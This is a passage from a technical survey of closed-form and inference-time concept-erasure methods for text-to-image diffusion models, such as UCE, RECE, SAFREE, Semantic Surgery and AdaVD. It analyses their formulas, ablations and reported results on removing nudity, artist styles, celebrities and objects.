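The edit therefore shifts the output for every input $v$ in the same direction, by an amount $c^{\top}N^{-1}v$ that depends on how much $v$ overlaps with the target. For example, if $P$ is empty, $N$ includes 0.1 times the identity, and a target and its neighbour have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the target's output moves 91% of the way to its anchor and the neighbour's output shifts by 73% of the full distance. Listing the neighbour in $P$ cuts its shift to 14%, but the target's output then moves only 81% of the way.

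Gandikota and colleagues tested how far this scales by erasing some of 1,000 artists and listing the rest as retained. After 100 erasures, FID on ordinary captions was 15.09, close to the original 14.49. After 500, it was 72.40, and the CLIP score had dropped from 31.32 to 21.06. They conclude that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But the retained list shrank as the erased list grew, so the damage could have come from erasing more artists, protecting fewer, or both.

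The choice of anchor also matters, partly because UCE edits only the last token of a name. With "sphere" as the anchor for "golf ball", the edit changes "ball" but not "golf". Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), found that a classifier still recognised a golf ball in 56% of images after this edit. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8% for the same object in their set-up.

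### RECE: erasing what the edit missed

When Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave a UCE-edited model the prompt "nudity", it drew landscapes or other unrelated pictures. It could still draw nudity from a different input. Their method, RECE, calculates that input and erases it too:

1. Apply UCE to the target embedding $c$.
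2. Find the embedding $c'$ whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to those of $c$ in the original model.
3. Apply UCE to $c'$, again mapping it to a harmless concept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 is another least-squares problem. With $l$ running over all the key and value matrices, RECE minimizes

$$\sum_l \lVert W_l\,c' - W_{0,l}\,c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c' \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

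$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_l W_l^{\top}W_l\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_l^{\top}W_{0,l}\Big)c$$

Gong and colleagues run three rounds for nudity and one for an artistic style. The whole procedure takes about three seconds.

Such an input exists because UCE's formula multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix $M$, the product of the two brackets, so that $W = W_0M$. If $M$ has an inverse, as it usually will, the embedding $M^{-1}c$ produces exactly the original keys and values in every layer. UCE has therefore moved the concept to another input without deleting it. There may be no typed prompt that produces this exact embedding, and Gong and colleagues fed theirs directly into the model as a vector, but an adversarial prompt only has to produce an embedding close to it.

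Each further round blocks the easiest remaining way to generate the concept. It also multiplies the weights by another matrix of the same kind, which usually has an inverse too, so no number of rounds provably removes the concept.

The same mechanism causes the damage. The derived embedding $c'$ doesn't belong to any particular word and can overlap with harmless content, so erasing it shifts the output for everything it overlaps with. Gong and colleagues found that quality clearly dropped on unrelated concepts when they erased $c'$ without the $\lambda$ term. That term keeps $c'$ short, which changes the weights less but also makes $c'$ reproduce the target less exactly.

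For a single concept, RECE's stronger erasure looks worth the extra damage to other images. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified model, 186 with UCE and 66 with RECE. FID between the edited and original models' images of ordinary scenes rose from 1.82 with UCE to 2.82 with RECE. The damage builds up with many targets. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after RECE was used to remove 100 celebrities, a face detector recognised only 22% of the people the model was supposed to keep.

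### CURE: weighting directions by their strength

RECE extends the edit one vector at a time. CURE, by Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), removes a whole subspace at once and needs no anchor output. As *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it, CURE builds the subspace from the text embeddings of several prompts, reweights its directions and projects the result out of the same weights that UCE edits. Leaving aside the part that protects retained concepts, the edit has the form

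$$W = W_0\Big(I - \sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i u_i^{\top}\Big)$$

where the $u_i$ are the singular directions of the target's embeddings. The factor $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each direction to remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. It depends on the direction's share of the energy, $r_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{a\,r_i}{(a-1)\,r_i + 1}$$

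The parameter $a$ controls how aggressive the edit is. For three directions that hold 80%, 15% and 5% of the energy, the rule gives:

| Share of energy $r_i$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

At $a = 1$, the rule removes each direction in proportion to its share. As $a$ grows, $\lambda_i$ approaches 1 for every direction with any energy, and the edit becomes an ordinary projection that deletes the entire subspace, including weak directions that are more likely to reflect incidental differences between the prompts than the target. Values in between remove most of the dominant direction and leave most of the others in place. Written as odds, the rule is $\lambda_i/(1-\lambda_i) = a\,r_i/(1-r_i)$, so doubling $a$ doubles the odds for every direction.

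Any $\lambda_i$ below 1 shrinks a direction without deleting it. With $a = 2$, the strongest direction keeps 11% of its length. If the text encoder could produce an input nine times as long in that direction, it would restore the original output.

Applying the same subtraction to the embedding before it reaches $W_0$ gives an identical result. That may be why Sun and colleagues class CURE as a method that works during generation. Shi and colleagues' method NLCE applies the spectral rule to the prompt's representation.

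### Double Projections: a hard constraint for retained concepts

UCE treats preservation as one penalty among others, so the best overall fit can still affect the output for a concept on the retained list. Double Projections, a method by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, allows only changes that leave the output for every concept on that list exactly as it was.

The first projection chooses the replacement. Where UCE takes a fixed anchor, Double Projections can take several safe concepts and use the part of the target's embedding that lies in their span. The second projection restricts the weight change. Let $c_\perp$ be the part of the target embedding orthogonal to all the retained embeddings. For one target, the formula then simplifies to

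$$W - W_0 = \frac{W_0(c^* - c)\,c_\perp^{\top}}{\lVert c_\perp \rVert^2}$$

This change differs from UCE's only in its last factor, which is $c_\perp^{\top}/\lVert c_\perp \rVert^2$ instead of $c^{\top}N^{-1}$. In the earlier example, the target now moves 100% of the way to its anchor and the listed neighbour doesn't move at all.

The edit can distort concepts that are not on the list of retained concepts. As a retained concept gets closer to the target, $c_\perp$ gets shorter and the weight change gets larger. At a cosine similarity of 0.99, an unlisted concept pointing along $c_\perp$ would shift about seven times as far as the target. If the target lies within the span of the retained concepts, the formula has no solution. For long lists, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore protect only the strongest singular directions of the retained embeddings.

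The evidence for the first projection is limited. The only ablation removes "church" from the newer FLUX model. With "factory" as the replacement, 12% of images still showed a church, compared with 3% when the safe subspace contained both "tower" and "factory".

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat their comparison with UCE as an ablation of the second projection, since both methods used the same anchors. Across ten objects on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the target remained recognisable in 7.8% of images with UCE and 0.8% with Double Projections. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 6.7 and 2.4 points respectively. Nearly all the difference in removal comes from "golf ball" and "cassette player", where editing only the last token hinders UCE. Without those two, the targets survive in 1.3% and 0.8% of images, but the losses on other objects are still 5.0 and 1.9 points. An appendix to *Closed-Form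 Concept Erasure via Double Projections* also gives results for UCE with every token edited. It labels them "golf ball", but the figures match those for "cassette player". Editing every token reduced UCE's loss on other objects from 20.8 to 16.2 points, still far more than the 3.3 points for Double Projections. The second projection therefore seems to improve preservation, but its benefit for removal is doubtful.

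Preservation still isn't perfect, because the guarantee covers only the exact vectors on the list. In a real prompt, the text encoder mixes information about a word's position and neighbours into its vector, so the vector differs slightly from the one on the list. On FLUX, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues edited the embedding layers, before this mixing, and the average loss on other objects was only 0.6 points. *HOSE* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint but builds a separate protected subspace for each layer.

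### Orthogonal Concept Erasure: rotating instead of adding

All the edits above add to or subtract from $W_0$. Sun and colleagues argue that this changes the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them, which they consider important for image quality. They base this on a small experiment with pictures of a cat. Halving the key and value weights made almost no difference, rotating each column separately ruined the images, and rotating all columns together changed the cat.

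Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) therefore multiplies the matrix by a rotation (or reflection) $P$, so that $W = PW_0$ with $P^{\top}P = I$. The simplest version keeps UCE's objective. With the targets, anchors and retained embeddings stacked as columns in $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$, the solution is

$$P = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^{\top} = W_0\big(C_*C_1^{\top} + C_0C_0^{\top}\big)W_0^{\top}$$

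is a singular value decomposition. When there are many targets, matching each one to its own anchor creates conflicting demands. The full method instead pushes the targets' subspace away from directions outside the anchors' subspace. It still protects retained concepts one by one, and adds a general term computed from all the tokens in a large set of COCO captions.

OCE edits only the keys, which is surprising if keys mostly control where things appear and values control what appears. Presumably the image positions stop attending to the target's token, so its unchanged value no longer matters. The edit is a rotation, so it destroys no information. But each layer has its own $P$, so unlike with UCE, a single embedding may not undo the edit in every layer.

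Sun and colleagues ran their main ablations while removing 100 celebrities:

| Version | Targets recognised | Retained people recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 18.3 |
| Each target matched to its anchor | 7.6% | 91.4% | 20.8 |
| Subspaces for targets and retained concepts | 4.5% | 93.0% | 18.1 |
| Without the general term | 6.7% | 94.3% | 22.8 |
| Erasure weight raised from 900 to 1,200 | 2.0% | 89.7% | 19.7 |

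Treating the targets as a subspace and including the general term both help. The evidence for protecting retained concepts one by one is weaker, because 4.5% and 3.4% differ by only about five images out of 500. Changing the anchor from "celebrity" to "car" made little difference. With "car", the detector recognised 4.5% of the targets and 94.7% of the retained people. The last row shows that rotation doesn't avoid the usual trade-off between removal and preservation.

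None of these ablations compares rotation with addition while holding everything else fixed. The version with the objective closest to UCE's, which matches each target to its anchor, scored 91.7% on the harmonic mean of removal and retention. SPEED, an earlier closed-form method that adds its change to the weights, scored 93.7% in the same test, so rotation alone is unlikely to explain OCE's 95.5%.

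## SAFREE and Semantic Surgery: editing the prompt's embedding

Unlike UCE and its successors, SAFREE and Semantic Surgery keep the weights fixed and edit each prompt's embedding before it reaches the U-Net. The edit can depend on what the prompt contains, so a harmless prompt can in principle pass through unchanged, whereas a change to the weights affects every prompt. Both methods therefore need a way to tell from the embedding whether the target concept is present.

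### SAFREE: flagging tokens

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a short list of phrases for the target concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The phrases' embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and these columns span the unwanted subspace. The matrix $P_C = C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$ projects any vector onto that subspace.

To find the tokens responsible for the unwanted meaning, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time. It averages the embeddings of all the other tokens into a single vector $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

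$$d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i} \rVert$$

If the average moves away from the subspace when token $i$ is missing, that token was pulling the prompt towards the target. SAFREE flags the token when

$$d_i > (1+\alpha)\cdot \text{mean of the other distances}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ in all experiments. Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with distances of 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.00. For the third token, the other distances average 1.00, so the threshold is 1.01 and SAFREE flags it. For each of the remaining tokens, the other distances average about 1.017 and the threshold is about 1.027, so a distance of 1.00 is too small.

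The rule only compares tokens within one prompt, so if all four distances were 1.05, the threshold would be about 1.06 and SAFREE would flag nothing, even if every word were explicit. The same word is also harder to flag in a long prompt than in a short one, because leaving out one of $N$ tokens shifts the average by $1/(N-1)$ of the gap between the average and that token.

Yoon and colleagues support their use of distance by showing that adversarial prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell tend to lie closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary COCO captions do. This is good evidence that distance can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but SAFREE's rule doesn't use a prompt's overall distance.

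### Two projections

SAFREE replaces each flagged token's embedding $p_i$ and leaves the others as they are:

$$p_i' = P_{\mathcal I}\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$$

The factor $I - P_C$ removes the part of the embedding that lies in the unwanted subspace. The factor $P_{\mathcal I}$ then projects the result onto the span of the prompt's averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$. Yoon and colleagues add this second projection because an embedding unlike anything in the prompt could disrupt the connections between the prompt's words and spoil the image.

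The second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. Take a prompt with two tokens, $(3,4,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and an unwanted direction $(1,0,0)$. The first projection turns $(3,4,0)$ into $(0,4,0)$. This vector lies outside the prompt's span, so the second projection moves it to $(1.92, 2.56, 0)$. The unwanted part has shrunk from 3 to 1.92. It disappears completely only if the part that SAFREE removes also lies in the prompt's span.

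### How long the edit lasts

SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some of the denoising steps. It calculates their number by comparing the original prompt $p$ with $p_{\text{proj}}$, a version in which it has projected every token:

$$t' = \gamma \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big), \qquad \gamma = 10$$

The sampler uses the edited embedding up to step $t'$, rounded to a whole number, and then switches back to the original embedding. The steps presumably count from the start of generation, because the prompt has little effect later on. Yoon and colleagues call the rule "self-validating" and say it filters undesirable prompts more strongly while staying close to the original model for safe ones.

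The formula allows much less adjustment than this suggests. If the projection changes nothing, the cosine is 1, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, and the edit lasts 5 steps, which is the minimum. If the two versions are perpendicular, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73 and the edit lasts about 7 steps.

The flagging rule protects harmless prompts. When SAFREE flags no token, the edited embedding is identical to the original, so it makes no difference how many steps use it. When SAFREE wrongly flags a token, the edit applies for at least five steps, and its effect depends on how far the two projections move that token. The prompt's strong effect in the early steps also helps explain how the method can work on harmful prompts. After about seven steps the sampler goes back to a prompt that still contains the unwanted words, so the first steps must already have changed what the picture will show.

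The last component changes features inside the model. A Fourier transform splits the features into coarse patterns (low frequencies), which carry much of the layout and colour, and fine ones (high frequencies). SAFREE computes the features for both the original and the edited prompt. Wherever a low-frequency value is larger with the edited prompt, it multiplies that value by a factor below 1. The description in *SAFREE* gives the opposite condition, but the formula fits the stated aim of reducing the low-frequency features that the edited prompt accentuates. If the two embeddings are the same, this component has no effect either.

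### What SAFREE's parts contribute

Yoon and colleagues tested the components on P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two sets of adversarial prompts for nudity. The unmodified model produced nudity for 98.7% of the P4D prompts and 95.7% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. FID compares images for ordinary captions with the unmodified model's own images. In the table, the "step rule" is the formula for $t'$.

| Version | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
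|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null embeddings for flagged tokens | 43.0% | 51.2% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Projection | 41.7% | 59.7% | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Projection and step rule | 46.1% | 59.8% | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Projection and frequency damping | 41.0% | 58.8% | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| Full SAFREE | 38.4% | 58.5% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

The first two rows compare projection with the cruder option of overwriting flagged tokens with null embeddings. Yoon and colleagues conclude that null embeddings degrade image quality and that projection removes nudity about as well, but the results are less favourable to projection. It improves FID by 1.1 points, measured on only 1,000 images, and CLIP score by 0.2 points, but raises attack success on MMA-Diffusion by 8.5 points. Most of SAFREE's effect seems to come from finding the right tokens, and less from what replaces them.

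The step rule by itself lets slightly more attacks through and barely changes quality. It helps mainly when combined with frequency damping, which seems to harm ordinary images unless it is limited to a few steps. Even the full method's images differ considerably from the original model's. On FID, which measures this difference, UCE scored 31.3. SAFREE is also slower than a model with edited weights, at 9.9 seconds per image against 6.8 for UCE on the same graphics card.

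### Semantic Surgery: subtracting from the whole prompt

The text encoder mixes each word's meaning into the tokens that follow it, so changing only the flagged tokens leaves traces of the unwanted concept in the others. In *Semantic Surgery* (NeurIPS 2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues argue that the U-Net can rebuild the concept from these traces. Their method therefore edits all the token embeddings at once.

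It relies on a well-known property of word embeddings: the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lands near "queen". If $e$ is the embedding of the whole prompt, $e_{\text{target}}$ that of the target's name and $e_\varnothing$ that of an empty prompt, the edit is

$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = e_{\text{target}} - e_\varnothing$$

The factor $\hat\rho$ estimates how strongly the target is present, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. Xiong and colleagues calculate it from the cosine $a$ between $e$ and $\Delta$:

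$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-\beta)/\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = 0.02$$

The $e$ in the denominator is the constant 2.718. The threshold $\beta$ depends on the task and ranges from −0.30 to −0.06. It is negative, probably because every prompt's embedding has a lot in common with the empty prompt's, which $\Delta$ subtracts. If $\hat\rho$ is below 0.5, the method leaves the prompt unchanged. For objects, $\beta$ is −0.12. A prompt with a cosine of −0.08 then gets $\hat\rho = 0.88$, so the method subtracts most of the target's direction. If the cosine is −0.16, $\hat\rho$ is only 0.12 and the method subtracts nothing.

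To check that one threshold can separate the two cases, Xiong and colleagues generated prompts for four concepts: "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For each concept, 100 prompts named it, 100 used a synonym or close variant, such as "seat" for "chair", and 100 named something else of the same kind, such as "lamp". The last group had clearly lower cosines, while the cosines for synonyms mostly overlapped with those for the concept's own name. Someone adding a different kind of target would need similar prompts to set $\beta$, so the method needs some calibration, though no training.

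Further tests on ten object classes suggest that the decision whether to edit matters more than the exact strength of the edit:

| Minimum $\hat\rho$ for an edit | Target survives, simple prompts | Target survives, paraphrases | Retained objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 24.2% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 3.5% | 84.9% |

Xiong and colleagues describe the method as stable for minimums between 0.05 and 0.5. But raising the minimum to 0.95 lets almost four times as many paraphrases through, even though it is the same as requiring a cosine just 0.06 higher. A threshold that is slightly too high could therefore leave a serious gap. Changing $\kappa$ from 0.02 to 1, however, made little difference. At $\kappa = 1$, $\hat\rho$ stays close to 0.5 for any realistic cosine, so the method subtracts only about half of $\Delta$ from every prompt it edits.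 If that removes objects just as well, calibrating the strength precisely adds little.

The subtraction is done position by position, even though the target's name rarely has the same position in the prompt as in its own embedding. It probably still works because most positions hold end tokens, which describe the whole text. If so, the method may not transfer directly to newer models that rely less on end tokens. Xiong and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

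### Several targets at once

To remove two targets, Semantic Surgery joins their names into one text, such as "gull, sparrow", encodes it, and subtracts the resulting direction once. It uses the highest $\hat\rho$ among the targets as the strength. Subtracting a separate direction for each target would remove the general meaning of "bird" twice, because both directions contain it. Encoding the names together should make the text encoder represent that shared meaning only once.

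Only targets that pass the threshold enter this text, so a list of 100 forbidden names has no effect on a prompt that resembles none of them. With UCE, the damage grows with the length of the list.

The direct evidence for joint encoding is a single set of pictures. Xiong and colleagues removed both animals from the prompt "dog and cat playing together". Joint encoding produced children playing, while adding the separate directions produced a muddled image. They give no measurements for this comparison, so it is unclear how often joint encoding helps or how many names it can handle in one prompt.

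### Checking the finished image

A target can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. With "tree" as the target, the prompt "a road" still produced trees, because the U-Net has learned that roads often have trees beside them. Xiong and colleagues call this latent concept persistence and add an optional feedback loop to deal with it:

1. Generate an image from the edited prompt.
2. Run a detector for the target concepts on the image.
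3. If the detector finds one, add it to the targets already found in the prompt, using the detector's score as its $\hat\rho$.
4. Subtract the new joint direction from the original embedding and generate the image again.

The loop removed the trees from the road. In the test on ten object classes, it reduced the share of images that still showed the target from 4.0% to 1.5% for simple prompts and from 6.4% to 2.0% for paraphrases. On the I2P prompts, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 47 to 1. This last result overstates the benefit because the loop also uses NudeNet to choose which images to regenerate, so any nudity it fails to detect is neither corrected nor counted. For objects, Xiong and colleagues used one detector in the loop and another, OWL-ViT, for scoring.

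Without the loop, an image takes 3.21 seconds, compared with 3.11 for the unmodified model. A second pass doubles the time. The average on I2P was 4.09 seconds, which would mean that the loop regenerated more than a quarter of the images. That is hard to reconcile with only 47 detections across 4,703 prompts. The loop may regenerate images with nudity scores below the 0.6 that Xiong and colleagues give as an example.

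### Results for objects

The ten classes come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and include airplanes, birds and trucks. Xiong and colleagues removed one class at a time and used three kinds of prompts: simple ones such as "a photo of" followed by the class name, paraphrases such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies", and paraphrases for the other nine classes. Receler, one of the methods compared, trains small add-on modules to erase a concept.

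| Method | Target survives, simple prompts | Target survives, paraphrases | Retained objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 99.1% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 28.2% | 85.5% |
| MACE | 0.4% | 13.8% | 79.1% |
| Receler | 2.5% | 10.0% | 81.6% |
| Semantic Surgery without feedback | 4.0% | 6.4% | 87.4% |
| Semantic Surgery with feedback | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.6% |

The methods differ much more on paraphrases than on simple prompts. For UCE, "jetliner" apparently doesn't overlap enough with "airplane". Semantic Surgery measures the meaning of the whole prompt, so it can respond to "jetliner" and "skies" together. Even without feedback, it handles paraphrases better than the other methods. Retained objects are recognisable in its images as often as in the unmodified model's, as one would expect if the threshold leaves nearly all harmless prompts unchanged.

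Feedback lowers accuracy on retained objects by about two points because its detector makes mistakes. When the target was "automobile", the detector sometimes mistook trucks for automobiles, and the loop then regenerated pictures that were fine. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 79.8% for this target, down from 87.6% for the unmodified model. Xiong and colleagues didn't test SAFREE here, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from editing the whole prompt instead of single tokens.

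### Where a concept ends

SAFREE uses a list of phrases to define what the target concept covers, and Semantic Surgery uses a name and a threshold. Neither method directly specifies whether removing "bear" should also remove "panda". GrOCE and Dynamic Semantic Steering try to find a concept's boundary from the arrangement of embeddings around it.

*GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph of the text encoder's vocabulary, with links between words whose embeddings are similar. Starting from the target, a score spreads along the links for up to two steps, and the eight words with the highest scores join the target's cluster. For "bear", the cluster includes "grizzly" and "panda". GrOCE then deletes every word in the prompt that is close enough to the cluster and encodes the shortened prompt again. When Han and colleagues removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy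 prompts fell from 28.6 to 16.9. FID for other characters was exactly 0, probably because GrOCE deleted nothing from their prompts and the model drew the same pictures as before. Without the clustering step, FID rose to 427, which suggests that GrOCE then deleted words for unrelated characters too. The method therefore needs some limit on which words to delete, but this result doesn't show that the graph works better than listing the eight most similar words. The cluster's fixed size is also arbitrary, and a user who wants to remove bears but keep pandas would have to edit the cluster by hand.

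*Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Gong, 2026; not the Gong of RECE) introduces Dynamic Semantic Steering (DSS), which finds the nearest harmless content and steers towards it. DSS estimates how densely examples of the target fill each part of the embedding space, starts at the densest point, and moves outwards until the density levels off. It then picks the most similar captions from a pool of harmless ones. For "nude" these include "young lady walking by the seaside", and for "weapon" they include a broom by a wall, but also a man cutting something with a knife. During generation, DSS compares features from a cross-attention layer in the middle of the U-Net with the average features of the target and of the harmless captions. If the features are too close to the target, DSS shifts them along the line from the target's average to the harmless one. A parameter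 $\lambda$ sets the distance: at $\lambda = 0$ the features move until they are level with the harmless average, and at $\lambda = 1$ they cover half that distance. DSS corrects the text embedding in the same way, and the two corrections work better together. With the text correction alone, 8.0% of images for "cat" and 12.0% for "Van Gogh" still showed the target. With the attention correction alone, the figures were 13.5% and 4.5%, and with both they were 2.0% and 0%. The automatic search did about as well as captions chosen by hand, so it seems to save work without finding a clearly better boundary. Weapons remained in 19% of images with the search and 25% with hand-picked captions, but for violence the figures were 35.5% and 30.5%.

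### Concepts that no word carries

A better boundary between words doesn't help when the unwanted content comes from the scene. The prompt "a road" can produce trees even though no token means "tree". SAFREE could flag "road" and weaken it, or GrOCE could delete it, but either would damage the road the user asked for, and leaving the word alone would keep the trees. Lowering Semantic Surgery's threshold enough to catch such prompts would also make it edit many prompts that would have produced harmless images.

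Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when a prompt only implies the harmful content. This is a serious weakness in practice, because many I2P prompts look innocuous. Gong found that a detector based only on text embeddings also made the opposite error, flagging prompts that contained a sensitive word but produced a harmless picture. Features from the middle of the U-Net separated harmful from harmless outputs better, since they already reflect the developing image.

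Semantic Surgery's feedback loop checks the finished picture for unwanted concepts instead of inferring them from the text, so it can only correct what a detector recognises. Xiong and colleagues didn't use it for artistic styles because they had no reliable style detector.

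## AdaVD and CARE: removing the concept inside cross-attention

SAFREE and Semantic Surgery edit the prompt embedding, which changes both the keys and the values in every cross-attention layer. AdaVD (Adaptive Value Decomposer) leaves the embedding unchanged and edits only the values, separately in each layer. Because the values depend only on the prompt, AdaVD still has to find the target concept in the prompt's words and cannot use information from the image being generated.

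### Why AdaVD edits values and not keys

Wang and colleagues want to change what appears in the picture without changing its layout. After the edit, image positions that would have attended to the word "Snoopy" still do, but the value they receive no longer contains Snoopy's features. If keys mostly control where things appear, the rest of the composition can stay as it was.

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later extension of the method, tested this division more directly by exchanging keys or values between prompts for a cat and a dog in the FLUX model. Exchanging the keys changed the pictures little, while exchanging the values turned one animal into the other. The evidence consists of example pictures, and it doesn't show that values are the only place to intervene. Orthogonal Concept Erasure, for example, removes celebrities by editing only the keys.

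AdaVD compares the target with the prompt position by position, but the target's name can appear anywhere in a user's prompt. AdaVD therefore copies the embedding of the name's last token ("gogh" in "Van Gogh") to every position except the start token. This embedding can represent the whole name because CLIP's encoder has already mixed the earlier tokens into it.

This choice suits named characters better than diffuse concepts. When Zhou and colleagues set the values of the content tokens to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Snoopy disappeared, but zeroing the end tokens was more effective for nudity. For diffuse concepts, Uni-AdaVD averages the embeddings from the last token of the name through to the end token. T5, a text encoder that FLUX uses, lets each token draw on the tokens both before and after it. Zeroing either group of tokens was unreliable with T5, so Uni-AdaVD averages all the word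 tokens.

Each layer turns the copied embedding into a target value $t$ and each token of the prompt into a value $v$. AdaVD then subtracts the projection of $v$ on $t$, multiplied by a shift factor $\delta$:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t^{\top}v}{t^{\top}t}\,t$$

At $\delta=1$ this is the ordinary projection, which turns $v=(3,4)$ into $(0,4)$ for $t=(1,0)$. At $\delta=0.5$, half of the component along $t$ remains, giving $(1.5,4)$.

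### The shift factor and its threshold

AdaVD calculates the shift factor for each token from the cosine similarity between its value and the target's:

$$\delta = \frac{s}{1+e^{-p\,(\cos(t,v)-\varepsilon)}}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ determines how similar a token must be before AdaVD removes much of it, $p$ sets how sharply the factor rises around that threshold, and $s$ is its maximum. Wang and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.93$, $p=100$ and $s=2$ for characters, styles and celebrities. The factor is then about 0.1 at a cosine of 0.90, exactly 1 at 0.93 and 1.9 at 0.96.

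The threshold protects neighbour concepts. "Mickey" has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "Snoopy", so a plain projection would remove a component 65% as long as Mickey's vector. With the threshold at 0.93, the factor is practically zero, so Mickey's value stays the same. The vector $(3,4)$ from the example would also stay unchanged, because its cosine with $(1,0)$ is only 0.6. When Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.6, pictures for Snoopy prompts changed excessively and pictures of Mickey changed too.

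A maximum of 2 means AdaVD subtracts more than the projection from tokens that closely match the target. At $\delta=2$, $(3,4)$ would become $(-3,4)$, which reverses the target's component instead of removing it. This overshoot may compensate for traces of the target in tokens below the threshold.

AdaVD failed on a prompt that mentioned *The Starry Night* as well as Van Gogh's style, presumably because the painting's title also evokes the style. Doubling $s$ or adding "Starry Night" as another target solved the problem. But a larger $s$ also causes larger changes to related concepts that should be kept, and nobody can list every phrase that evokes an artist.

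AdaVD uses the same threshold in every layer, although similarities differ from layer to layer. Uni-AdaVD sets a separate threshold for each layer, based on the gap between the similarities of target and non-target concepts in that layer.

### Removing several concepts

As with Semantic Surgery, subtracting each target separately would remove their shared part more than once. For example, with targets $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and the value $(3,4,5)$, separate subtraction gives $(-3.84,1.12,5)$, which still has components along both targets.

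AdaVD avoids this with Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which turns the targets into perpendicular directions that span the same space. It keeps the first target, removes the part of the second that lies along the first, and rescales the remainder to length 1. In the example, the second direction becomes $(0,1,0)$. Subtracting the projections onto the two perpendicular directions gives $(0,0,5)$, which has no component along either target.

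These perpendicular directions no longer correspond to single concepts, so AdaVD can't calculate a meaningful shift factor for each of them. It instead writes the part to be removed as a weighted sum of the original target vectors and multiplies each term by that target's own factor. This requires the target vectors to be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because two targets with the same meaning wouldn't need separate entries.

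AdaVD can still subtract the wrong amount when targets are nearly parallel. The part to be removed in the example, $(3,4,0)$, equals −2.33 times the first target plus 6.67 times the second. If the first target's factor were 0 and the second's were 1, AdaVD would subtract $(5.33,4,0)$, although the projection on the second target is only $(3.84,2.88,0)$. The high threshold should limit such errors, because a factor becomes large only when the value is almost parallel to that target.

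Preparing ten targets took four seconds on an A40 graphics card, and each image then took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.4 for SLD and 0.9 for MACE. But MACE first needed almost nine minutes of preparation and training.

### The cartoon-character tests

Wang and colleagues erased one, two or three cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each concept, they generated ten images from each of 80 prompt templates. They measured removal by the CLIP score on prompts for the target, and preservation by the FID between the original and edited models' images for retained concepts, with lower scores being better on both.

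| Erased | Method | CLIP, Snoopy | CLIP, Mickey | CLIP, SpongeBob | FID, Pikachu | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | SPM | 23.89 | – | – | 23.89 | 19.61 | 18.26 |
| Snoopy | MACE | 20.78 | – | – | 81.99 | 43.27 | 65.97 |
| Snoopy | AdaVD | 20.28 | – | – | 5.79 | 2.32 | 6.07 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | SPM | 23.16 | 22.81 | – | 31.77 | 21.96 | 23.69 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | AdaVD | 20.29 | 19.93 | – | 5.84 | 2.41 | 6.43 |
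| All three | SPM | 22.81 | 22.35 | 20.82 | 39.83 | 22.68 | 25.31 |
| All three | AdaVD | 19.39 | 19.73 | 20.34 | 6.85 | 2.79 | 7.26 |

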